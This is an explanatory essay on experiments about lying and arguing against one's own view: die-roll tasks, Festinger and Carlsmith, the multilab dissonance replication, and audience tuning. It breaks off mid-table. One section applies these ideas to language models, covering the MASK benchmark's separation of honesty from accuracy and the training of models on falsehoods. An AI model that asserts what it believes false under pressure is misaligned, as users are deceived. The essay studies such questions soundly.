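# Whether practising deception or arguing against one's own view changes a person's honesty, and what this suggests about language models

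## What could change when people practise saying false things

People often say things they do not believe without intending to cheat anyone. Debaters argue the side they are assigned, lawyers argue their clients' case, actors speak their lines, and volunteers in psychology experiments lie because the experimenter asks them to. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how this affects the speaker. Most of their experiments measured whether the speaker's opinion changed, and far fewer measured whether the speaker became more or less honest.

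Suppose a student who thinks university should be free is assigned the other side in a class debate. She spends two evenings building a case for tuition fees and argues it well. A week later, a friend asks what she really thinks, and she says fees are fairer than she used to believe.

Her answer has four possible explanations. She may have persuaded herself, so that her belief changed. Her memory may have changed, so that she now recalls the version of the evidence she polished for the debate. She may have become more skilled at lying, and so better at sounding convinced of things she rejects. Or she may have become more willing to lie, caring less than before whether what she tells a friend is true, and the answer happens to suit the people she is with. Only the last of these, a greater readiness to deceive when she is free to tell the truth, is a change in her honesty.

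### Why a changed belief is not a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition with four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Whether the statement is actually false does not matter. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and he believes it, he has not lied even if there are none. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, though he is sure this is false. He has lied even though the comrade happens to be there.

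By this definition, the student who now supports tuition fees is making a sincere assertion when her friend asks what she believes and she tells them. One can still object to her reasoning, since she spent two evenings collecting the evidence for one side and her new view may rest on worse grounds than her old one.

Someone who faithfully reports a false memory is also mistaken, not dishonest. Skill at lying is separate from how often a person lies, since a skilled liar may lie much less often than a clumsy one. A researcher who records only what people say after the debate cannot tell whether they have changed their minds or are lying, because both kinds of people can say exactly the same sentence.

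### Who is listening, and who gains

The practices also differ, and most can be sorted by whether the listener knows the words may be insincere and by who gains from them.

| | The listener knows the words may be insincere | The listener takes the words as sincere |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker gains** | A bluff at poker | A self-serving lie, such as a padded expense claim |
| **Someone else gains, or nobody in particular** | Acting; arguing an assigned side in a debate or in court; an instructed lie told to the experimenter who asked for it | A white lie told for another person's sake; an instructed lie told to an outsider |

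Some of these placements are rough. Actors and lawyers, for instance, are paid, but not for making anyone believe that a part or a brief is their own opinion. Instructed lies appear twice because laboratory studies use both lies that deceive someone and lies that don't. A volunteer who denies holding a certain playing card, to an experimenter who told her to deny it, deceives nobody. But a volunteer who tells the next participant that a dull task was fun does deceive someone, even if she says it at the experimenter's request.

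Whether a speaker is practising deception may depend on what the listener knows. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) quotes the poker professional Phil Hellmuth, who gave another player a false account of his cards after a hand. Hellmuth counts this as part of bluffing and writes that he never lies outside poker, though his own word is weak evidence of that. The paper explains the difference by guilt, which a speaker feels to the extent that the listener ends up with less than the speaker thinks the listener expected. On this account, regular players expect false table talk, so the speaker has nothing to feel guilty about. If that is right, a person could say false things for years to people who discount them and keep an ordinary reluctance to lie everywhere else.

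Whether people lie also depends on who gains. In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguished lies that help the listener at the liar's expense from lies that benefit both. A large fraction of their participants were reluctant to tell even the second kind. Some people seem to dislike lying itself, apart from any harm it does, and practice might weaken that dislike.

### Measuring belief, memory and skill

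Psychologists usually measure a changed belief with an attitude scale. For example, they ask a student who has argued for tuition fees to rate the fairness of fees from 1 to 7, and compare her rating with those of students who never argued for fees. The method is easy to use, but she might mark a 5 only because she argued for fees in public and wants to look consistent.

When people are paid for accuracy, such shading costs them money. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked 60 people to guess what percentage of earlier participants had reported each of six results in an experiment. A perfect set of guesses earned 5 Swiss francs, and each percentage point of total error reduced the payment by 0.04 francs. This method requires a fact to score the answer against. A researcher could pay the student for an accurate estimate of how many poorer applicants fees put off,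 but not for the accuracy of her view that fees are fair.

Researchers measure changes in memory by comparing what people recall with a record of what happened. They can measure skill at lying by timing the lies, or by showing recordings to judges and counting how often the judges are fooled.

### Measuring willingness to lie

Willingness to lie is harder to measure, because the researcher has to tempt people to lie but leave them free not to. The most common tool is the die-roll task, introduced by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the result. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters were out of the room, so a student who rolled a 6 could type 5 without anyone knowing.

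Researchers can measure the lying because a fair die lands on each face equally often. If all 389 first-time participants were honest, about 65 should have reported each payoff.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students expected if all are honest | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Students who reported it | 25 | 28 | 45 | 49 | 106 | 136 |

The 25 students who reported a 6, which paid nothing, presumably told the truth, since they had no obvious reason to lie. People who are honest whatever they roll will get a 6 one time in six, so these 25 reports suggest that about 150 students, or 39% of the group, were honest in this way. There were 136 claims of 5 francs, about 71 more than expected by chance. Students determined to claim the maximum would roll a real 5 one time in six and have no need to lie, so the 71 extra claims represent only five-sixths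 of them. That gives about 85 students, or 22%, who would claim 5 whatever the die showed, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi treat this as an upper limit. There were also more 4s than expected, so some students evidently lied but stopped short of the top prize, perhaps because a 4 looks less suspicious.

These results don't show which students lied. Roughly half of the 136 students who claimed 5 francs had probably rolled a 5, and their reports look just like the others. A study of practice could therefore use the task to show that a group which rehearsed lying reports higher numbers than a group which did not, but not to track the decline of one person's honesty.

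The sender-receiver game, which the economist Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005, lets researchers identify which individuals lied. The sender sees how much each player would earn from each of two options, then claims that one of them will earn the receiver more. The receiver, who never sees the payoffs, picks an option. Battigalli and colleagues report that 36% of senders lied when a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1. When it gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $10, 17% lied. When both sums were $10, 52% did.

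Those differences might reflect only concern for the other player's money, so Gneezy also ran versions in which the first player chose an option and sent no message. To keep the odds comparable, the choice took effect 80% of the time, about as often as receivers had followed the message. In these versions, 66%, 42% and 91% of players chose the selfish option, so many people who would not lie for the money would take it when they didn't have to lie.

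The game can also miss deception, because a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead by telling the truth, and the experimenter will record the message as honest.

### How often people lie without any practice

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, last revised 2019) pooled 90 studies of the die-roll type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put every result on one scale, where 0 means that a group earned what honest reporting would have earned and 1 means that everybody claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes made very little difference. The Zurich students averaged 3.52 francs, against 2.50 for honest reporting, or about 0.41 on this scale, so they were less honest than most.

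*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered 558 experiments and estimated what share of people lied at all. The estimates were 51% in sender-receiver games, 52% in die-roll tasks, 30% in coin-flip tasks, and 48% in matrix tasks, where people mark their own arithmetic puzzles and pay themselves for each one solved. The two meta-analyses are compatible because half the people can lie while the group forgoes most of the money it could get by lying, if many of the liars lie only a little or had little to gain.

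The die-roll figure is an upper bound because it comes only from the missing reports of the lowest result, and the people who rolled that result had the most to gain from lying. It is also noisy. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a study that the meta-analysis had coded as 100% liars. Sixty people each tossed a coin four times and earned a euro for every tails. About four of them should have tossed no tails, but nobody reported that, and the estimate for all sixty was based on those four missing reports. The post also objects to the averages because they combine twelve Franciscan nuns with students and count one experiment, with a chocolate as the prize, 48 times. Gerlach and colleagues corrected their data in reply and got 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips.

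A substantial minority of participants, and perhaps half, will probably lie for small sums when nobody can catch them. The percentage depends heavily on who is playing and for what. An experiment on practice therefore needs its own comparison group rather than a baseline from earlier studies. Testing the same people before and after practice is not enough by itself, because their reports can change without it. Of 111 people who took part in the Zurich experiments twice, 52% reported a 4 or a 5 the first time and 77% the second, with no known training in deception in between.

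### Three terms for reading the experiments

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If students who argued for fees rate them 4.6 on average, the others rate them 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When d is 0.2, a randomly chosen person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group only about 56% of the time.

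A demand effect arises when participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. Private die rolls reduce this problem because nobody can check an individual's report, but studies of practice face a particular form of it. If a researcher tells someone to lie twenty times and then hands them a die, they may well conclude that the session is about lying.

For a registered report, a journal accepts the design and planned analysis before anyone collects data, and publishes the result whatever it is. This guards against publication bias, the tendency for striking findings to be published more often than null results. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of that bias in almost every measure of dishonesty they examined, so a registered report deserves more weight here than an ordinary paper with the same sample size.

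### The question about language models

A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training. People ask models to argue one side, play villains and write misleading copy, and researchers sometimes deliberately train them on false text. The text of a conversation is the model's context, which shapes later replies but does not change the weights. A new conversation starts without that text unless someone carries it over. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the weights and can affect any later conversation. People do not have this separation, and the student's two evenings of preparation left traces in the same brain that later answered her friend. Researchers can therefore test separately whether one-sided text affects what a model asserts later in the same conversation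 and whether training on falsehoods affects what it asserts elsewhere. Some of what a model writes on request is not a sincere assertion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls playing devil's advocate or a character "performative assertions", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. For other statements, researchers have borrowed the philosophers' distinction between honesty and accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores the two separately, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a statement made under pressure as honest if it matches the belief the model gave earlier. "Belief" here can simply mean the answer a model gives when nothing is pushing it towards another. If training led a model to repeat a falsehood even without pressure, and it gave the same answer under pressure, it would score as inaccurate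 but honest, much like the student who talked herself into supporting tuition fees.

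## Writing essays against one's own view

The student who argued for tuition fees and then warmed to them did much the same as the volunteers in some early experiments. In studies published in 1954 and 1956, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. Other participants only listened to the speech, or read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports that the improvisers' private opinions moved further towards the speech than those of the listeners and readers. Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves by mentally rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it, a process psychologists call self-persuasion.

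In 1953, Herbert Kelman expected that people who received a larger reward for stating a view they rejected would come to accept it more, but he found that they accepted it less. The result was hard to interpret because the larger reward had also induced more people to make the statement, so the groups he compared contained different sorts of people. Leon Festinger had a theory that predicted the result, and he and James Carlsmith set out to test the prediction properly.

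### Paying students to say a dull task was fun

Seventy-one male students from an introductory psychology course at Stanford University took part. Each spent half an hour using one hand to fill a tray with 12 spools, empty it and fill it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat beside him with a stopwatch and took notes, to make this look like the whole experiment.

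The experimenter then falsely said that the study compared people who came to the tasks with no introduction and people who had first heard from a paid student that the tasks were fun. Students in the control group went to wait for an interview. The experimenter, acting embarrassed, asked the others for a favour. He said that the paid student had cancelled and the next participant was already waiting. He offered some students $1 and others $20 to step in and stay on call for the future.

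Students who agreed went next door and told a young woman that the tasks were enjoyable. The woman, an undergraduate playing a part, objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, but most students assured her that it was very interesting. They had been instructed to lie and, as far as they knew, were deceiving an outsider.

Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group the student belonged to asked what he had thought of the experiment. The interview was supposedly part of the psychology department's review of all its experiments, which gave the students less reason to please the man who had just paid them. They gave these average ratings, with 20 students in each group:

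| Rating from −5 to +5 | Control | Paid $1 | Paid $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Desire to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The $1 group rated their enjoyment 1.8 points higher than the control group did (d ≈ 0.8) and 1.4 points higher than the $20 group did. If the size of the payment made no difference, a gap that large between the two paid groups would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The $20 group's ratings were barely higher than the control group's. Answers about taking part again showed the same pattern but varied too much between students to be strong evidence. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about how much they had learned, a question unrelated to the lie.

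Festinger and Carlsmith started with 71 students and analysed 60. Of the 11 they left out, five suspected the real purpose, three refused the money, two told the woman that the tasks were boring and that they had been paid to praise them, and one demanded her phone number so he could call and explain. So six of the 51 students asked to lie refused, confessed or tried to put it right, and their behaviour is the closest thing in the experiment to evidence about honesty. Leaving students out may also have affected the main result, since seven of the 11 came from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. If the students who hated the tasks most were also the most likely to own up, dropping them would have slightly raised the $1 group's average rating of the tasks.

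### Why a smaller payment should change opinion more

Festinger's theory starts from two thoughts that do not fit together, here "the tasks were dull" and "I told her they were fun". He called the discomfort of holding such thoughts cognitive dissonance. Other thoughts do fit with having said it, such as "I got $20 for it" or "the experiment needed it". Festinger and Carlsmith write D for the sum of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C for the sum of those that fit with it, with important thoughts counting for more. The total dissonance then depends on

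D / (D + C).

Suppose D is 4 for every student, and the experimenter's request adds 1 to C. If a dollar adds another 1, the ratio is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. If twenty dollars add 11, it is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. These numbers are invented, and the paper offers no way to measure D or C, so the formula can predict which group will feel more dissonance but not how much.

A student cannot take back what he told the woman, but he can reduce D by deciding that the tasks weren't so dull. The student with the higher ratio has more reason to do this, so opinion should change most when the payment is just large enough to get a student to lie. A student could also increase C, for instance by deciding that the experiment mattered to science. The $1 students did rate its scientific value somewhat higher than the $20 students did, but the difference could easily be chance.

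### Rival explanations

Festinger and Carlsmith recognized that self-persuasion might explain their result too, if the $1 students had tried harder to convince the woman. They had secretly taped the conversations, and two raters who did not know the payments scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the tasks. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so effort in the conversation does not explain why the $1 students changed more. Such effort could still explain part of the change in both groups. The tapes captured two minutes of talk and could not show what the students thought of but didn't say.

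Daryl Bem proposed another explanation in the 1960s, which he called self-perception. People often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone who hears a man praise a task for a payment of $1 will probably conclude that he liked it, whereas a payment of $20 would be enough to explain the praise. Bem thought the man draws the same conclusion about himself, and that he can do so without feeling any discomfort.

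The textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes how choice became central to dissonance theory as researchers added conditions to it. After an influential 1967 paper by Linder, Cooper and Jones, researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse. The usual task became the counterattitudinal essay, which argues for a position its writer rejects. Psychologists call this design induced compliance. A recent experiment on GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin also varied the freedom to refuse.

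In 1984, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued that people change their attitudes when they feel responsible for a bad result they could have foreseen, such as helping to bring in a policy they oppose, and that inconsistency alone was not enough. A 1974 experiment by Zanna and Cooper had supported the idea that unpleasant tension plays a role, since people who could blame their tension on something else changed their opinions less. In 1996, Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported attitude change even when the essay could do no harm. Many researchers then dropped the requirement of harm but still held that people must feel they chose to write the essay.

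| Explanation | Why the opinion changes | Should free choice increase the change? | Does it require discomfort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance from inconsistency | The writer makes the belief fit the essay | Yes, because the writer has less excuse for the essay | Yes |
| Dissonance from responsibility for harm | The writer plays down the harm by favouring the policy | Yes, and without choice there should be little change | Yes |
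| Self-perception | The writer infers a belief from having written the essay | Yes, because a forced essay reveals little about its writer | No |
| Self-persuasion | The writer thinks of good arguments for the other side | Only if it makes the writer think harder | No |

*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists four possible processes of self-persuasion. People may remember the arguments for their assigned side better, or seek them out. They may also trust arguments more when they consider them their own, and they can tailor the case to their own beliefs.

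Greenwald's own experiments suggested that people also judge arguments differently when they merely expect to argue against their own view. He asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether college education should be general or specialised, then told them which side they would defend in an essay. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten arguments, five for each side, was valid. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about as many arguments from each side.

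Greenwald then asked for their opinions again, on a scale from 0 (general) to 20 (specialised), and ended the experiment before anyone wrote an essay. Students who initially favoured general education averaged 10.15 if they expected to argue for specialised education and 6.87 if they expected to defend their own view. Students who initially favoured specialised education averaged 13.10 if they expected to argue against it and 14.08 if they expected to defend it. Part of these gaps may come from students who hardened their views as they prepared to defend them. But the assignment alone seems to have made students consider the other side more fairly, and the same may happen to debaters. If opinions change this way, the new opinion could be better founded than the old one.

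### The replication in 39 laboratories

By the 2010s, giving people a choice about whether to write the essay had become the standard way to produce dissonance, but the evidence for it came from small experiments. In a well-known 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, 30 students in three groups of 10 wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The effect size was d = 2.40, compared with about 0.4 for a typical effect in social psychology. Meta-analyses of induced compliance had put the average at 0.81 and 0.51.

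Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) modelled *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on that experiment. For this registered report, they recruited 4,898 students across 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

In all but two laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees. Bergen used harder exams, and a university in Tehran used classes at 6 a.m. Most students had rated the policy at least a week earlier, among other questions about student life, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial fee increase and wanted arguments from both sides, but that it already had enough against, so they should write only in favour. They also read that the committee would base its decision on what students sent in. Students had up to five minutes to write three short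 paragraphs.

The experimenter told students in the low-choice group to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form saying they would get their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote. A third group had the same choice but wrote about other topics for future committees to look into. The experimenters did not know which of the students given a choice were writing about fees, so they could not nudge them towards the expected answer.

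Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be at the university the following year. They also excluded one laboratory where more than half the students dropped out or had disrupted sessions. That left 3,822 students, of whom 2,724 had rated the policy both before and after.

| Average | Essay for the policy, high choice | Essay for the policy, low choice | Essay on other topics, high choice |
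|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude a week or more before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude just after the essay (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, in students asked both times | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the high-choice groups felt freer to refuse, but this made no difference to their opinions. Among those who wrote for the policy, opinions moved 1.00 points with high choice and 0.97 with low choice, an effect size (d) of about 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.11. The experiment was large enough to detect a d of 0.2 with near certainty, so any effect of choice under these conditions is much smaller than the textbooks had assumed.

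Writing the essay did have an effect. High-choice students who argued for the policy moved 0.53 points further than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.31). A randomly chosen student from the first group would have moved further than a randomly chosen student from the second about 59% of the time.

Half a point is about 7% of the scale's range. The high-choice essay writers ended at 2.60, still 2.4 points below the midpoint of 5. They had started out opposing higher fees almost as strongly as the scale allows, and their opposition weakened only a little.

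Students who wrote about other topics also moved up by about half a point, so testing only the essay writers before and after would have attributed their whole one-point rise to the essay and roughly doubled its apparent effect. The other students had started so close to the bottom of the scale that random variation in their answers could hardly lower their scores, and reading that a committee was seriously considering the policy may have made some of them less opposed to it.

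The results were similar under other analyses. Earlier researchers had usually excluded students who refused to write or who included arguments for their own side. This can create a false effect, because the people who hold their view most strongly are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in their main analysis. When they excluded them, attitudes shifted by 1.05 points in the high-choice group, 0.96 in the low-choice group and 0.50 in the neutral group. Averaging four attitude questions produced the same pattern, and results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

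The absence of a choice effect counts against the theory that people change their views only if they feel responsible for the essay. It also counts against Bem's self-perception theory, because people should infer less about their own beliefs from an essay they were ordered to write. Vaidis and colleagues instead reject Bem's theory because the essay made people uncomfortable, and discomfort plays no part in the theory. This objection seems weaker, because an unpleasant task could cause discomfort that doesn't change anyone's mind.

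Self-persuasion explains the results most easily. Students who spent a few minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees became slightly more favourable to them, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. But the experiment had no group that read arguments for higher fees without producing any, so it cannot show that producing them mattered. If self-persuasion is right, students who wrote more persuasive essays should have changed their views more. Raters scored how persuasive each essay was, but Vaidis and colleagues left those scores for later analysis. Some students may also have adjusted their answers to look consistent with their essays.

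The essay also differed from the lie in the 1959 experiment. The committee had asked for arguments on one side "whatever one's personal opinion", so someone who wrote in favour of higher fees was not claiming to want them. The Stanford students told a woman, face to face, something about their own experience that they thought was false. The replication did not include a lie of that kind or vary the payment, so it weakens the general case for dissonance but does not directly test whether people who lie for $1 come to believe the lie.

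### Discomfort and changing one's mind

According to every theory of dissonance, people change their opinions because the inconsistency feels bad. Vaidis and colleagues asked students how they had felt while writing. Those who wrote in favour of the policy reported somewhat more discomfort than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.22 in the high-choice groups) and considerably more conflict (d = 0.58). The degree of choice students had again made no difference.

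They then tested whether these feelings could explain the change in attitude. Just after the essay, the high-choice students who had written for the policy were 0.46 points more favourable to it than those who had written about something else. If discomfort had caused this difference, the gap should be smaller between students who felt equally uncomfortable. Instead, adjusting for discomfort widened the gap to 0.51, and adjusting for conflict widened it to 0.63. Among the high-choice students who wrote for the policy, those who felt worse were less favourable to it.

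Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018) had found the same pattern earlier, in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*. They had Swedish students argue for cutting the student aid of anyone who failed an exam. Students who remembered feeling more negative emotion while writing had changed their attitudes less, and those who remembered more positive emotion had changed them more. The researchers suggest that the students felt bad at first, but that some came to agree with their essays and then felt better about having written them.

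This could also explain the replication, since the students there rated their feelings after giving their opinions. But the students who most hated the policy may have disliked writing the essay most and changed their opinions least. A single rating of emotion taken at the end cannot separate these explanations. The theory can also accommodate either result, which is a weakness. If the most uncomfortable students had changed their opinions the most, that would have counted as evidence for dissonance too.

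### Whether the low-choice students felt free

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long studied dissonance, objected that the low-choice students did not feel forced enough. These students had rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale and higher than in many earlier experiments. If even moderate freedom causes dissonance, both groups would have felt it and changed their views.

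The replicators responded in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They looked at 61 earlier studies that had reported how free people felt. In nine of them, the low-choice group had felt even freer than the replication's low-choice group, and researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance. Dissonance theorists also disagree about whether attitude change should rise steadily with freedom or begin only at some threshold. The objection holds only if the threshold is low enough that both groups in the replication had passed it. If attitude change rises steadily, the high-choice group's attitudes should have changed more than the low-choice group's.

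Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of the group they were in. Students who wrote in favour of the policy changed their attitudes to match the essay only if they reported high freedom of choice. Pauer and colleagues conclude that the feeling of choice matters, as the theory held, but that the experimenter's script may no longer produce it reliably.

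Sleegers and colleagues reply that this is a correlation from an unplanned analysis. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when she has to argue for them and also be less likely to change her mind, without one causing the other. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not explain. Students also rated their freedom after giving their opinions, so someone who had come round to the policy might well have remembered the task as more voluntary.

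The random assignment is better evidence than these ratings. Assignment to the high-choice group raised people's feeling of freedom by about two points on a nine-point scale, but raised attitude change by only 0.03 points. If feeling free made people change their minds, such a large rise should have changed their opinions more.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that pandemic precautions gave students something else to blame for their tension, that the essays were too long, and that a short task beforehand made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if students had blamed masks for their tension, the essay should have had no effect either. They add that if a brief earlier task can prevent dissonance, people would hardly ever feel it in daily life, because they have nearly always just been doing something else.

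### How small the earlier experiments were

Sleegers and colleagues also listed 104 earlier studies in which people had more or less choice about writing an essay against their own view. The median study had 13.5 people per condition and the largest had 70. None had a preregistered plan. The experiments behind the theory's main revisions were also small. Linder, Cooper and Jones had 10 or 11 people per condition, and Zanna and Cooper had 10. Two of the 1996 experiments on harmless essays had totals of 20 and 22 people.

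With 13 or 14 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If journals mostly published significant results, the published effects would therefore look large even if the true effect were small or absent. The older meta-analytic average of 0.81 is about what such selection would produce, though this does not prove that it happened. A researcher would need about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, the size of the essay's effect in the replication.

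The Stanford experiment had 20 students per group, so two groups had to differ by about 0.64 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. The argument rests on the difference between the $1 and $20 groups, which was about 0.7, only just above that threshold. This famous result may be correct, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

The debate has continued since the replication. In 2025, Harmon-Jones and four colleagues blamed many failed replications in their field on poor laboratory methods. Replication Index's *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don’t?* criticises this argument for holding replications to a stricter standard than the original studies. A registered report, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, proposes using the replication data to test whether the effects are stronger in more individualistic countries and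 among people who see themselves as more independent of others. This could reveal a choice effect in some groups that the overall average hides. However, it would not be a new experiment, and results differed little between laboratories, so there is little reason to expect a large effect in any of them.

### How long the change lasts

Most of these experiments measured attitudes within minutes of the essay, but Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues measured them again about six days later. Their 106 students rated their agreement with a cut in student aid from 0 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average was 0.58 about nine days before the essay, 1.33 just after it and 1.25 six days later, so nearly all of the change remained.

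Only 39% of the students became more favourable, by 2.2 points on average, while 56% did not change and 6% became less favourable. A small average change can therefore mean that a minority changed their minds a good deal.

There was no comparison group, though, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the essay. In the replication, students who wrote about other topics also moved by half a point. The Swedish researchers had also excluded anyone who initially rated the policy at 4 or more. When researchers select people for low scores, the average tends to rise on a second test even if nothing has happened in between. The final questionnaire reminded students that they had written about the policy, which may have prompted some to repeat their earlier answer. Greenwald cites two experiments from the late 1960s in which opinions lasted longer when people had argued for them than when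 they had only heard the arguments, which suggests that the effect can last more than an hour.

### Attitudes and later lying

All these experiments measured what people thought of a task or a policy, and none measured whether people became more willing to lie. Festinger and Carlsmith could almost have tested for a change in honesty, because 40 of their students had just lied to a stranger for money and 20 others had not. But they asked both groups about the tasks and the experiment, and gave neither a chance to lie for their own benefit.

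## Adjusting a message to please an audience

The student who argued for tuition fees may have given her friend a new answer because she remembered the evidence as she had presented it in the debate. The essay experiments cannot show whether this happens, because they measured opinions and not memory. Other psychologists have studied whether a milder kind of insincerity affects memory. People often slant what they say towards what the listener already thinks, which psychologists call audience tuning. For example, an employee who would otherwise call a job candidate careful may call him hesitant when talking to a manager who dislikes him.

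In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes reported that people who slant a description to please an audience later remember the original facts as closer to what they said. This is known as the saying-is-believing effect.

### Describing Michael to someone who likes or dislikes him

Higgins and Rholes had participants read about a man named Donald. Later researchers have mostly kept the design and changed the details. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) called the man Michael and ran three experiments with students in Cologne.

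The experimenter tells each student that the study is about how people perceive and describe one another. The student will read about Michael, a volunteer in a long-running project, and then write a description of him, without using his name, for another volunteer, Armin. Armin has to work out which of about 30 volunteers the description fits. The experimenter casually adds that Armin knows Michael, telling some students that Armin seems to like him and others that Armin doesn't seem to like him.

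The student then reads six short passages about Michael, each of which can be read favourably or unfavourably about equally well. In one, once Michael decides to do something "it is as good as done", and he rarely changes his mind even when he perhaps should. A reader could call him persistent or stubborn. In another, he uses coupons and avoids lending money to friends, so he could be thrifty or stingy.

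Next, the student writes the description. If she heard that Armin likes Michael, she might write that Michael sees things through, and if she heard that Armin dislikes him, she might write that he never backs down. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the experimenter asks her to write out the original passages from memory, keeping the same words and order as far as possible. Two raters who don't know what she heard about Armin score the tone of her description and of her recalled text from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

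All the students read the same text, so if those who wrote for a friendly Armin recall it more favourably, the difference must come from what they heard about him or what they wrote for him. Higgins and Rholes had already separated these possibilities. Some of their participants learned the recipient's opinion and expected to write to him but never did, and their recall showed no slant. Participants who did write recalled a slanted version, even when they first tried to recall the text two weeks later.

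In the first Cologne experiment, 65 students described Michael to a listener, Armin. Their descriptions averaged +1.00 when Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when he disliked him. Before the memory test, the experimenter told about half the students that Armin had recognised Michael from their description. Among these students, recall of the original text averaged +0.84 if Armin liked Michael and −0.63 if he disliked him, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. In a random pair with one student from each of these two groups, the student who had written for an Armin who liked Michael would have the more favourable recall about 80% of the time. But the gap of about 1.5 points is small on an 11-point scale, so the students' recall was slanted rather than completely changed.

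### Why a message might change a memory

Psychologists first explained the effect by what happens while a person writes. A writer who calls Michael stubborn goes over the details that fit that label more than the other details. Ten minutes later, the description is fresher in the writer's memory than the passage. It is also in the writer's own words, which people generally remember better than someone else's. A writer who tries to recall the passage may therefore recall the description instead. If this were the whole explanation, events after the writing should make little difference.

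Higgins later proposed a more social explanation. In *Shared Reality*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) define a shared reality as the experience of holding the same view of something as another person, and they set four conditions for it. The student must think that she and Armin share an opinion, not just that they use the same words. The opinion must be about something specific, in this case Michael. She must have a suitable motive for sharing it, such as wanting to know what Michael is really like or wanting a connection with Armin. And she must feel that she has succeeded. A student who can't tell whether Michael is persistent or stubborn can then adopt Armin's opinion, and she remembers Michael as stubborn because she has come to believe that he is.

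To test this, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll gave students news about Armin after they had finished writing. In two of the experiments, the experimenter said either that Armin had identified Michael or that he had failed. In two of them, Armin was either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser. These were the average tones of the recalled text:

| Experiment | Listener | Did he identify Michael? | Recall if he liked Michael | Recall if he disliked Michael | Gap |
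|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (65 students) | Another volunteer | Yes | +0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Another volunteer | No | +0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
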